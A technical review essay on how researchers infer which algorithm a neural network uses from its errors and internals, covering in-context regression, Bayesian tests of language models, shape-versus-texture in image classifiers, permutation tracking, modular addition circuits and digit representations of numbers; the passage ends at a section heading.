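Gradient descent needs 15 steps to get as far as Newton's method does in 4, and this ratio roughly doubles with each additional Newton iteration.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type on problems with 20 weights and up to 40 examples. To see its progress, they froze the network and trained a separate readout at each layer to predict *y*. They then asked how many steps of each algorithm would produce errors most like those of that layer, measuring likeness by the cosine similarity between the two lists of errors. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched roughly three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient steps needed to keep up grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.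 (At the later layers, the best-matching number of gradient steps fitted the errors about as well as Newton's method did. The evidence is in how many steps it took.)

They also chose data on which gradient descent does badly. When inputs vary 100 times as much in some directions as in others, gradient descent is slow to learn the weights for the directions with less variation, and here it took 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer's performance still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on the easier data.

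These results rule out plain gradient descent with any fixed number of steps per layer, but they don't show that the transformer uses Newton's method in particular. An algorithm called BFGS showed the same steady correspondence with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They also note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method and converges as fast.

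Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with *k* + 8 layers can perform *k* Newton iterations. But the trained network makes about three iterations' worth of progress per layer, so it can't be using the weights from the proof, which perform one iteration per layer. The experiment also isn't purely behavioural, because it uses a probe to read a prediction from each layer. The probe doesn't show that the next layer starts from that prediction and improves it, as an iterative algorithm would.

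### Attacks designed for one algorithm

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues tested whether transformers use gradient descent by looking only at the networks' answers. They altered examples in the prompt so that a particular algorithm would output a wrong value they had chosen, then checked whether a transformer would output the same value.

The idea works even with one weight. Starting from zero, one gradient step with learning rate *η* gives the prediction

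$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i \, x_{\text{new}}$$

With four identical examples of *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, a learning rate of 0.25 and a new input of 1, one gradient step predicts 0.25 × 8 = 2, and so does least squares. An attacker who wants the answer 10 can change the *x* in one example from 1 to 17. One gradient step then predicts 0.25 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 34) = 10. Least squares divides the same total of 40 by the new sum of squared inputs, 292, and predicts 0.14, so the attack makes its prediction wrong but doesn't produce the answer the attacker wanted.

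The attacks moved the answers of single-layer linear transformers almost exactly to the attacker's target. They also increased the errors of GPT-2-style transformers of several depths, but did not move their answers to the target. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these transformers do not take one step of gradient descent. This conclusion is narrow, because von Oswald proposed one step per layer, and a network that took eight steps would also miss a target calculated for one. The convergence rates are better evidence against one step per layer.

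Attacks also transferred poorly between GPT-2-style transformers and least squares. The further the attacker's target was from the true answer, the more their predictions differed, especially when the attack had been designed against the transformer. This is also evidence against Newton's method, which converges to the least-squares answer. But the transformer was trained on inputs of ordinary size, so it might approximate Newton's method well on those and badly on an input as large as 17. The attacks therefore rule out a faithful implementation of least squares that works on every input, but not an approximate one that works on inputs like those in training.

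Anwar and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers. They transferred badly between larger networks, even though these had the same architecture and training recipe and similar accuracy on normal prompts. The larger networks may have learned different algorithms, but Anwar and colleagues say that the networks might instead have learned different versions of one algorithm, and that their test can't distinguish these possibilities.

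### Whether predictions follow Bayes' rule

Another popular theory is that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. A close match with Bayesian predictions can't establish this, because a method such as ridge regression can match a Bayesian posterior mean without computing a posterior. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked instead for a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the observations carries no information.

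They give the example of a clinical trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished treatment. A company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 outcomes, one after another, to estimate how the trial will end. Since the order of the patients is irrelevant, the model's forecast for patient 51 should be the same as its forecast for patient 100. This is the martingale property. For observations *Z* and any number of steps *k*,

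$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

The model generates data for patients 51 to 99 before it predicts patient 100. The property therefore requires that the generated data leave the forecast unchanged on average.

A Bayesian with no initial opinion about a success rate will estimate it as (successes + 1)/(patients + 2). After two successes in three patients, the estimate is 3/5, or 0.6. If the Bayesian then imagines a fourth patient, there is a 0.6 chance of a success, which raises the estimate to 4/6, and a 0.4 chance of a failure, which lowers it to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. A learner that overreacted to the imagined success and raised its estimate to 0.75 would average 0.65. Its own guesses would have raised its estimate on average, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

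They tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 by giving them a list of observations, having them continue it many times, and checking whether the continuations drifted. They set the acceptable range of drift by running the same procedure on a real Bayesian model. When the list had 50 zeros and ones and the models added 25 more, most stayed within the range, although GPT-4 often didn't. Violations were more common when the models added 100. When the observations were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they compared except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a list of patients with symptoms and diagnoses written out in words.

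Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are their weakest evidence because, as they point out, even a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. The failures on shorter continuations are harder to explain this way.

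Passing the test would have proved little, because a model that ignored the data and always forecast a 70% success rate would satisfy the martingale property. So Falck and colleagues also measured whether the models became more certain as they saw more data. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did so more slowly than a Bayesian would.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers aren't exact Bayesians, but argue that the departures are small and come from positional encodings. These mark where each token stands in the prompt, so a transformer can respond to the order of examples even when the order means nothing. In Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B, they restarted the position numbers at every example. This reduced the variance in predictions caused by shuffling the examples by a factor of about 21, and made the predictions only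 slightly worse. In a control task where the first example really did matter, the same change increased the model's loss (its penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) more than fivefold.

Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. Without positional encoding, the order of the examples made no difference beyond rounding error. This was inevitable, because such a network pools its examples and can't tell one order from another. The position change in Qwen is more informative because it explains the model's sensitivity to shuffling. That sensitivity is related to what Falck and colleagues measured, but isn't the same. Chlon and colleagues didn't show that restarting the position numbers stops a model's forecasts from drifting as it generates its own data.

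Their other argument concerns how much the departures worsen the model's predictions. After 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were worse than the Bayesian ones by only 0.020 bits each. But Chlon and colleagues point out that by then, a Bayesian forecast is almost the same as the observed frequency. The two differ more after four observations, and there the model's forecast, averaged over different orders of the observations, was closer to the Bayesian one.

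The Bayesian was much harder to distinguish from a person who adds one to each count before dividing. That rule gives the Bayesian answer for someone with no initial opinion, as in the clinical example. A network could follow it by counting and adding one, without representing a range of possible success rates. The evidence supports the claim that the model computes something close to the Bayesian function, but provides very little information about which algorithm it uses.

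Chlon and colleagues then patched activations that carried the count. This restored 85 to 88% of the difference between the donor and base predictions, while patching random directions restored none of it. The model therefore uses the count, but every algorithm in this comparison would also use it.

### Shape and texture in image classifiers

The dispute over image classifiers began with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), in which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. Normal photographs can't distinguish these hypotheses because outline and fur appear together, so the team used style transfer to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

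When people answered with either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the three other networks in the main comparison also favoured texture. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random artworks, its share of shape choices rose to 81%, so the preference for texture doesn't follow from the architecture alone. Geirhos and colleagues took the original difference as evidence that people and networks classify images by fundamentally different strategies.

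Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a preference in a conflict is different from reliance. A network might choose the elephant because its skin is more conspicuous, even if it relies mainly on shape in normal photographs. They also find three flaws in the images and procedure:

- The textures still contained colours and pieces of outline.
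- Texture covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture in a network that adds up evidence from across the image.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. A smoothing filter reduces texture while keeping most edges, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

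| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The same architecture did much better with modern training, so this reliance depends on how the network is trained.

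Comparing columns is less reliable than comparing rows because the treatments weren't equally strong. When Burgert and colleagues checked their methods on 800 images, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This difference in strength may explain some of the gap between 80 and 28. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

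The two papers also classify image features differently. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere, so they counted a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognised small parts of objects, largely regardless of their arrangement, could therefore choose "texture" in the first experiment and fail without "local shape" in the second. Both experiments are evidence against a network depending mainly on global shape, but they provide much weaker evidence about what it uses instead.

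Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the cue-conflict test and Burgert and colleagues' suppression method. In many of the conflict images, one of the two categories is hard to recognise, as with a keyboard whose shape disappears under elephant skin. When convolutional networks could answer with any of their usual labels, on average they named the shape category for 4% of the images and the texture category for 21%. The original score ignores the remaining answers. It is also the same for a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right as for one that gets 80% and 20% right. Kim and colleagues object that the suppression method doesn't fully account for fine texture. Their own benchmark tests shape and texture in separate images and reports a score for each.

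### Agreement on individual images

All these percentages discard information about which images a system got wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues used that information to measure error consistency, which is how far two systems succeed and fail on the same images beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. They used a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

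Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the proportion of images on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. For two classifiers that each get 80 out of 100 images right, that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa then depends on how their errors overlap:

| Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
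| 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, so only kappa distinguishes the three cases.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard convolutional networks with people. The networks agreed with one another even more than people agreed with one another, despite their different architectures. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for the images with conflicting shape and texture. CORnet-S has feedback connections, and its developers modelled it on the primate visual system, but it made much the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50.

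They treat a kappa of zero as showing that two systems use different strategies. This holds for systems that make some errors and always give the same answer to the same image, but it can fail for noisy systems. If two copies of one procedure each failed at random on 20% of images, with every image equally difficult, their errors would be unrelated and kappa would be zero. In the experiments, people agreed with one another well above chance, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between people and networks.

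Two systems that use different strategies can still have a high kappa, and kappa ignores which wrong answers they gave. If one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it an oven, kappa counts them as agreeing.

### Training networks to reproduce errors

In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to make the errors that people and animals make, then compared the networks' internal activity with brain recordings.

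Radmard and colleagues studied a visual memory task. A subject sees two coloured items, waits, and then receives a cue to recall the colour of one of them. Most answers are close to the right colour, but some are close to the colour of the other item. These swap errors give the distribution of answers a second peak. A network trained to be as accurate as possible normally produces only one peak. The second peak still didn't appear when the researchers added noise to such a network or placed the items closer together than in training.

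Radmard and colleagues therefore trained recurrent networks to reproduce the whole distribution of answers. Real experiments have too few trials for this, so they generated the training data from a statistical model of swap errors. They set the model's parameters by hand to imitate known patterns, rather than fitting them directly to human or animal responses.

The brain recordings came from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques doing a similar task. Before the cue, the activity representing each item's colour traced a loop in its own plane, and the two planes were at right angles. After the cue, the planes rapidly turned until they were parallel. Networks trained with a realistic swap rate of 5 to 10% reproduced this turn. Networks trained for accuracy did not, and neither did networks trained by the new method on data without swaps, which shows that the training method wasn't enough on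 its own.

In a second version of the task, the cue was a location that could vary continuously. People make more swap errors when the items are close together, and only a network trained on that pattern showed the turn. A network that swapped equally often at every distance did not, even though its answers also had two peaks. The comparison with the monkeys is looser here because they never did this version; their items were always in the same two places. Still, this result is the clearest evidence for the claim in the abstract of *Setting up for failure* that fitting a few features of behaviour is not enough.

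The results suggest that detailed errors can narrow down the mechanisms a network is likely to learn, given a particular architecture and training method. These errors don't identify the mechanism, because a different architecture trained on the same answers might develop different internal activity. Experimenters can best treat the network as a source of candidate mechanisms to test. For example, Radmard and colleagues predict that swap errors should be more common on trials in which the two colour planes are already closer to parallel before the cue appears.

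## Small trained networks with equal accuracy and different algorithms

Researchers can more easily judge what errors reveal when they can list the candidate algorithms and look inside the network to see which one it uses. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks allow both. Because the task is exactly defined, researchers can write out several procedures that solve it and work out what each would look like inside a network. These networks also take little compute to train, so researchers can train many and check whether they all learn the same procedure. They often learn different ones, even when every network gets nearly every answer right.

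### Tracking a sequence of rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow objects as they change places. Each input is a list of permutations (rearrangements) of three or five objects, and the network must give the order after each one. Many other problems that involve a changing state, such as evaluating a logical expression, can be translated into the five-object version of this task.

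Take three objects in the order ABC and apply four actions:

1. Swap the first two objects, giving BAC.
2. Swap the last two, giving BCA.
3. Swap the first two, giving CBA.
4. Move the first object to the end, giving BAC.

The sequential algorithm works through the actions one at a time. A transformer that handled one action per layer would need 100 layers for 100 actions. Pythia-160M, the small language model used in most of the experiments, has only 12 layers, so its success on long sequences rules out this version of the algorithm without any examination of its internals.

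The associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions instead. It relies on the fact that grouping doesn't affect the result:

$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

In the first layer, the network combines actions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement that moves the first object to the end (ABC becomes BCA), and actions 3 and 4 into another that swaps the last two objects (ABC becomes ACB). The second layer combines these two rearrangements, which takes ABC to BCA and then to BAC. Each layer doubles the number of actions covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions.

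The parity-associative algorithm starts with a shortcut. The parity of a permutation is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Actions 1, 2 and 3 are one swap each and action 4 takes two, which makes five, so the final order must be an odd one: BAC, ACB or CBA. A few layers are enough to find the parity of a sequence of any length, because the network only has to count the odd actions. It then works out the remaining information by combining actions in pairs, as in the associative algorithm. That information could be, for example, which object ends up last. Here it is C, and BAC is the only odd order that ends in C. (Li and colleagues leave the details of this combining step open, and different training runs represented the remaining information differently.)

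If both algorithms run perfectly, they give the same answer to every sequence. Behaviour can distinguish them only when they fail.

### What patching and probing found

Li and colleagues ran a network on two inputs, a donor and a base, that differed only in their first action. At a chosen layer, they copied the donor's activations into the base run at every position from the first up to a cut-off, and measured how far the output moved towards the donor's final order. Repeating this with later cut-offs shows how far information about the first action has travelled along the sequence by that layer.

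In the four-action example, copying position 1 is enough before the first layer. After one layer, position 2 holds the combination of actions 1 and 2, so the patch has to include position 2. After two layers, the last position holds the combination of all four actions, so the patch has to reach the end. On longer sequences, if the network uses the associative algorithm, the required stretch should keep doubling with each layer.

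The parity-associative algorithm makes the same prediction only when the donor and base sequences have the same final parity. If their parities differ and the last position has already received the base sequence's parity, a patch that leaves out that position can change the remaining information but not the parity. The output should then move only part of the way towards the donor's answer and keep the base sequence's parity.

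| Measurement | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Patch needed to restore the donor's answer | Doubles in length with each layer | The same if the parities match; the whole sequence, after a few layers, if they don't |
| Probe for the full order | Reads about twice as many positions with each layer | The same |
| Probe for parity | Improves along with the probe for the full order, or doesn't work | Works at every position after a few layers |

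For each number of objects, Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 actions and used 90% of them for training. They usually started with a copy of Pythia-160M already trained on ordinary text. The patching results fell into two groups, one matching each column of the table, and each network's probing results matched the same column as its patching results. The researchers found no evidence of the sequential algorithm, or of a parallel one that processes the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers.

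Some of these networks had the same starting weights and training data but learned different algorithms only because they received the data in a different order.

The patches that produced answers with the wrong parity are the best evidence for the parity-associative algorithm, because they show that the network uses parity separately from the rest of the answer. A probe alone could mislead here, because some of the associative networks also encode parity in their final layer.

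### Scoring parity separately

Both types of network are accurate on inputs up to roughly the length they trained on and much less accurate on longer ones. The associative networks usually stay accurate on longer inputs than the parity-associative ones, but no accuracy level separates the two types. Li and colleagues therefore scored each answer twice, once for the full order and once for parity alone, and recorded the length at which each score fell below 98%. Both scores fell at the same length in associative networks, while in parity-associative networks parity stayed accurate at lengths where the full order was already wrong more often.

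Two networks can have the same overall accuracy even if one gets the parity right far more often. Suppose each gets the order of three objects right on a third of very long sequences. The first always gets the parity right and guesses among the three orders with that parity. The second computes the correct order for 20% of sequences and guesses among all six orders for the rest, so it is right on 20% + 80%/6, or one third. But it gets the parity right on only 20% + 40% = 60% of sequences, compared with 100% for the first. An experimenter can find this difference by scoring the same answers for parity.

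The sequences have to be long enough for the difference to appear. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. After training on sequences of 25 actions, all five got both parity and order right at that length. The difference appeared only when training moved on to sequences of 50.

Errors also distinguish the two types early in training. Parity-associative networks first learn the parity for the whole sequence and only later the full order, while associative networks improve at both together. Li and colleagues used errors after 10,000 training steps to classify the networks in their later experiments, which looked at what determines the algorithm:

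- GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types.
- Pythia models mostly became associative if they had already learned from text, and parity-associative if they started from random weights.
- Training a network to predict parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm.
- The size of the network made little difference.

Classifying networks by their errors was reasonable here because patching and probing had already narrowed the candidates to two algorithms and shown which errors each one produces. Without that work, parity scores that stay high after full-order accuracy falls would suggest only that the network computes parity separately. They would not show whether it combines the remaining information in pairs.

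Li and colleagues also warn that all of these signatures, including the internal ones, are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithm as they describe it. A network that shows the predicted pattern may be doing something more complicated, and they think this is likely. They therefore call their networks "AA-type" and "PAA-type", after the initials of the two algorithms.

### The clock and the pizza

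The two algorithms in the permutation study fail differently on long inputs, but modular addition has a fixed set of inputs, and a network can get all of them right. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. (An ordinary clock does this with 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.) About a third of the one-layer networks learned to represent the numbers as points around circles. The paper describes two ways of using such a circle.

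The clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. To add angles, a network has to multiply coordinates, because

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

A transformer's attention mechanism can do this multiplication.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is on a line through the centre at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the network can get the answer by identifying the line. This takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and a transformer's ordinary (non-attention) layers can compute absolute values easily.

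Opposite numbers cause trouble for the pizza algorithm. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer *c* show the same weakness. If *w* is the angle that the point moves when a number goes up by one, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

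The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong ones.

This should produce a distinctive pattern of errors, concentrated on certain differences between *a* and *b*, but the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined in detail was 100% accurate, and so was the clock network. The pizza network avoids these errors by using several circles with the numbers arranged in different orders. For instance, numbers that differ by 10 are 177° apart on one of its three main circles but 43° apart on another, so the second circle can supply the answer.

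Zhong and colleagues exposed the predicted errors with an ablation that removed everything except one circle from each network's number representations. The pizza network's overall accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain differences between *a* and *b*. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. An experimenter who checked only the intact networks' answers could have tried all 3,481 possible inputs without seeing any of these errors.

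The networks' output scores, or logits, contain more information than their answers. In the intact pizza network, the logit of the correct answer varies clearly with the difference between *a* and *b*, while in the clock network it doesn't. Someone who could see the logits could therefore have told the two networks apart without changing anything inside them.

The pizza network had fixed attention that weighted both numbers equally, while the clock network learned its attention weights. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of the learned attention between these extremes, their measures switched from indicating the pizza algorithm to indicating the clock algorithm. Some networks appeared to use a mixture of the two.

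### Two algorithms or two versions of one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed how different these networks are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This method doesn't work directly for addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on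 that circle, and that the groups from several circles overlap at the correct answer.

McCracken and colleagues prove that, under their model of the neurons, the number of circles only has to grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in all three kinds of network. When they replaced neurons with simple fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate under a wide range of training settings. They still describe clock and pizza circuits as very different at the lower level, comparing the circuits to two programs that search a graph in the same order, one using a linked list and the other a queue.

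In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They took the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the hidden neurons that use the same circle and plotted each group's joint activity for every input. The plot showed a filled disc, as averaging predicts, rather than the ring that adding angles should produce. They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and found that the networks with fixed attention and those with learned attention had nearly the same internal geometry.

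I think this is good evidence that the original clock network isn't a pure clock, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. The remaining differences in geometry were small but statistically significant, and some neurons in the networks with learned attention had an extra term that depends on the sum of the two numbers. The two kinds also had overlapping but clearly different distributions on the measures that Zhong and colleagues proposed.

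The disagreement is partly about how much two procedures can differ before they count as different algorithms, and computer scientists have no agreed answer. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 21 and 6, one version divides 21 by 6, leaving a remainder of 3, and stops because 3 divides 6. Another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, going from 21 to 15, 9 and 3, and then from 6 to 3. Some people would call these the same algorithm, since division can be done by repeated subtraction, while others would call them different. Blass and colleagues argue that the answer can depend on what the algorithm is for.

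*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* is more optimistic. It defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are essentially the same. This definition falls between treating every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. However, the paper presents its rules for what counts as "essentially the same" as a starting point, not a final list.

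Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare the algorithms of two neural networks at a chosen level of detail, without having to name the algorithms. They make altered versions of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's internal representations are any closer to those of its own altered versions than to those of the other network. They tried this on hand-built networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and all the networks were at least 96% accurate. The test measures the degree of similarity, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting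 algorithms.

To infer an algorithm from errors, it helps to describe the candidates in enough detail that they predict different results. Describing the two permutation algorithms as versions of a single algorithm would be accurate, since both combine actions in pairs, but it wouldn't predict which networks keep getting the parity right on long sequences. Similarly, calling the clock and the pizza two forms of one theorem doesn't explain why only one of the networks failed at particular differences when it had a single circle left.

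### The number of components that carry the answer

Networks can also differ in mechanism without any clear difference in algorithm. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The researchers counted how many components they had to patch to change a network's answer reliably.

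In each test, the network read three digits in the base run and three others in the donor run. He and colleagues copied the values of some hidden units from the donor run into the base run, and the network then read three more digits. This patch succeeded if the output was right for the donor's digits followed by the new ones. They tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of digits and found the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

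They did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture. Those five were trained the same way except for the random numbers used. The models had to complete sentences that name two people and then describe one of them giving something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over a drink, the answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The donor prompt repeated "Mary" instead of "John". For each model, He and colleagues tested every combination of its 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

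| Model | Accuracy on the task | Success of best two heads | Success of best three heads | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

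Some of these counts depend heavily on the threshold. Seeds 49 and 343 count as needing two heads at the 90% threshold only because their best pairs barely pass it. The gap between GPT-2 small and the other models depends much less on the threshold, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time and every other model's best pair succeeds more than 90% of the time. Task accuracy doesn't reveal this gap, because GPT-2 small's accuracy is in the middle of the range.

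A larger count doesn't imply a different algorithm. Three heads may carry the same information that two heads carry in another model. The five seed models have their best pairs in similar places, with one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The recurrent networks might all switch between "odd" and "even" whenever they read a one, but store the current state across different numbers of units. The counts matter more for someone who wants to repair or monitor a network, because patching two units would be enough in only some of these networks.

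The count can also change within a single network. In ten recurrent networks, the size of the smallest sufficient set changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. Over the second half of its training, one of the GPT-2 models went from needing two heads to three and back to two at the 95% threshold, while its accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

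## Digit errors in arithmetic and the rival accounts of how numbers are stored

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text rather than from one exactly defined task, so researchers cannot derive candidate algorithms from a task definition. They have drawn some candidates from the models' mistakes instead. But one pattern of addition errors fits at least three accounts of how these models store or add numbers, and interventions have only partly distinguished between them.

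### Errors in a single digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers. This model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so it doesn't have to process them digit by digit. Most of its wrong answers still differed from the correct one by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, often not the last. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. GPT-4o made similar errors on longer sums.

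If a model stored each number as a single quantity, like a position on a ruler, and added with a little noise, its errors should form a bell curve around the right answer. If the right answer were 833, for example, 834 would be a more common error than 823. Levy and Geva found that the errors did not fit this pattern, and inferred that the model stores each digit separately. They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in one digit. If it stored each number as a noisy quantity, it should find 121 and 122 much harder to tell apart than 121 and 221. But it was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.

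This is good evidence against the ruler. A network that does seem to add roughly in this way makes quite different errors. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, and every answer on the test set was within 2 of the correct one. But ruling out the ruler doesn't establish that Llama stores digits, because there are other possibilities.

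### Editing one digit inside the model

Levy and Geva next trained probes to read digits from the models' activations, placing each digit on a circle with ten positions so that 9 is next to 0. On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B (averaged over layers from the third onwards) and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases were accurate no more than about 20% of the time, and a probe trained to read the whole number from one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

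To test whether the model uses this information, they edited its layer 3 activations on prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". The edit moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry. Editing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. They counted an answer as close if it missed the intended number by about one step of the edited digit, such as 100 for the hundreds digit. The last column gives the rate for random answers from 0 to 999.

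| Digit edited | Exactly the intended number | Close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

A random replacement would produce the exact number 0.1% of the time, and a comparable edit along a straight line did so less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output.

The result is fairly weak evidence for the digit hypothesis, though. The edit missed the intended number in at least 85% of cases, and about half of the answers weren't close to it. Levy and Geva had also multiplied the edit by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with numbers, in case the model held other representations of the same number. They accept that it may. The task was also limited, since "375 + 0" only requires the model to repeat a number. Even a successful edit would show only that the digit code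 influences which number the model outputs, not that the model adds digit by digit or that its natural errors begin in this code.

### Three ways to get 360

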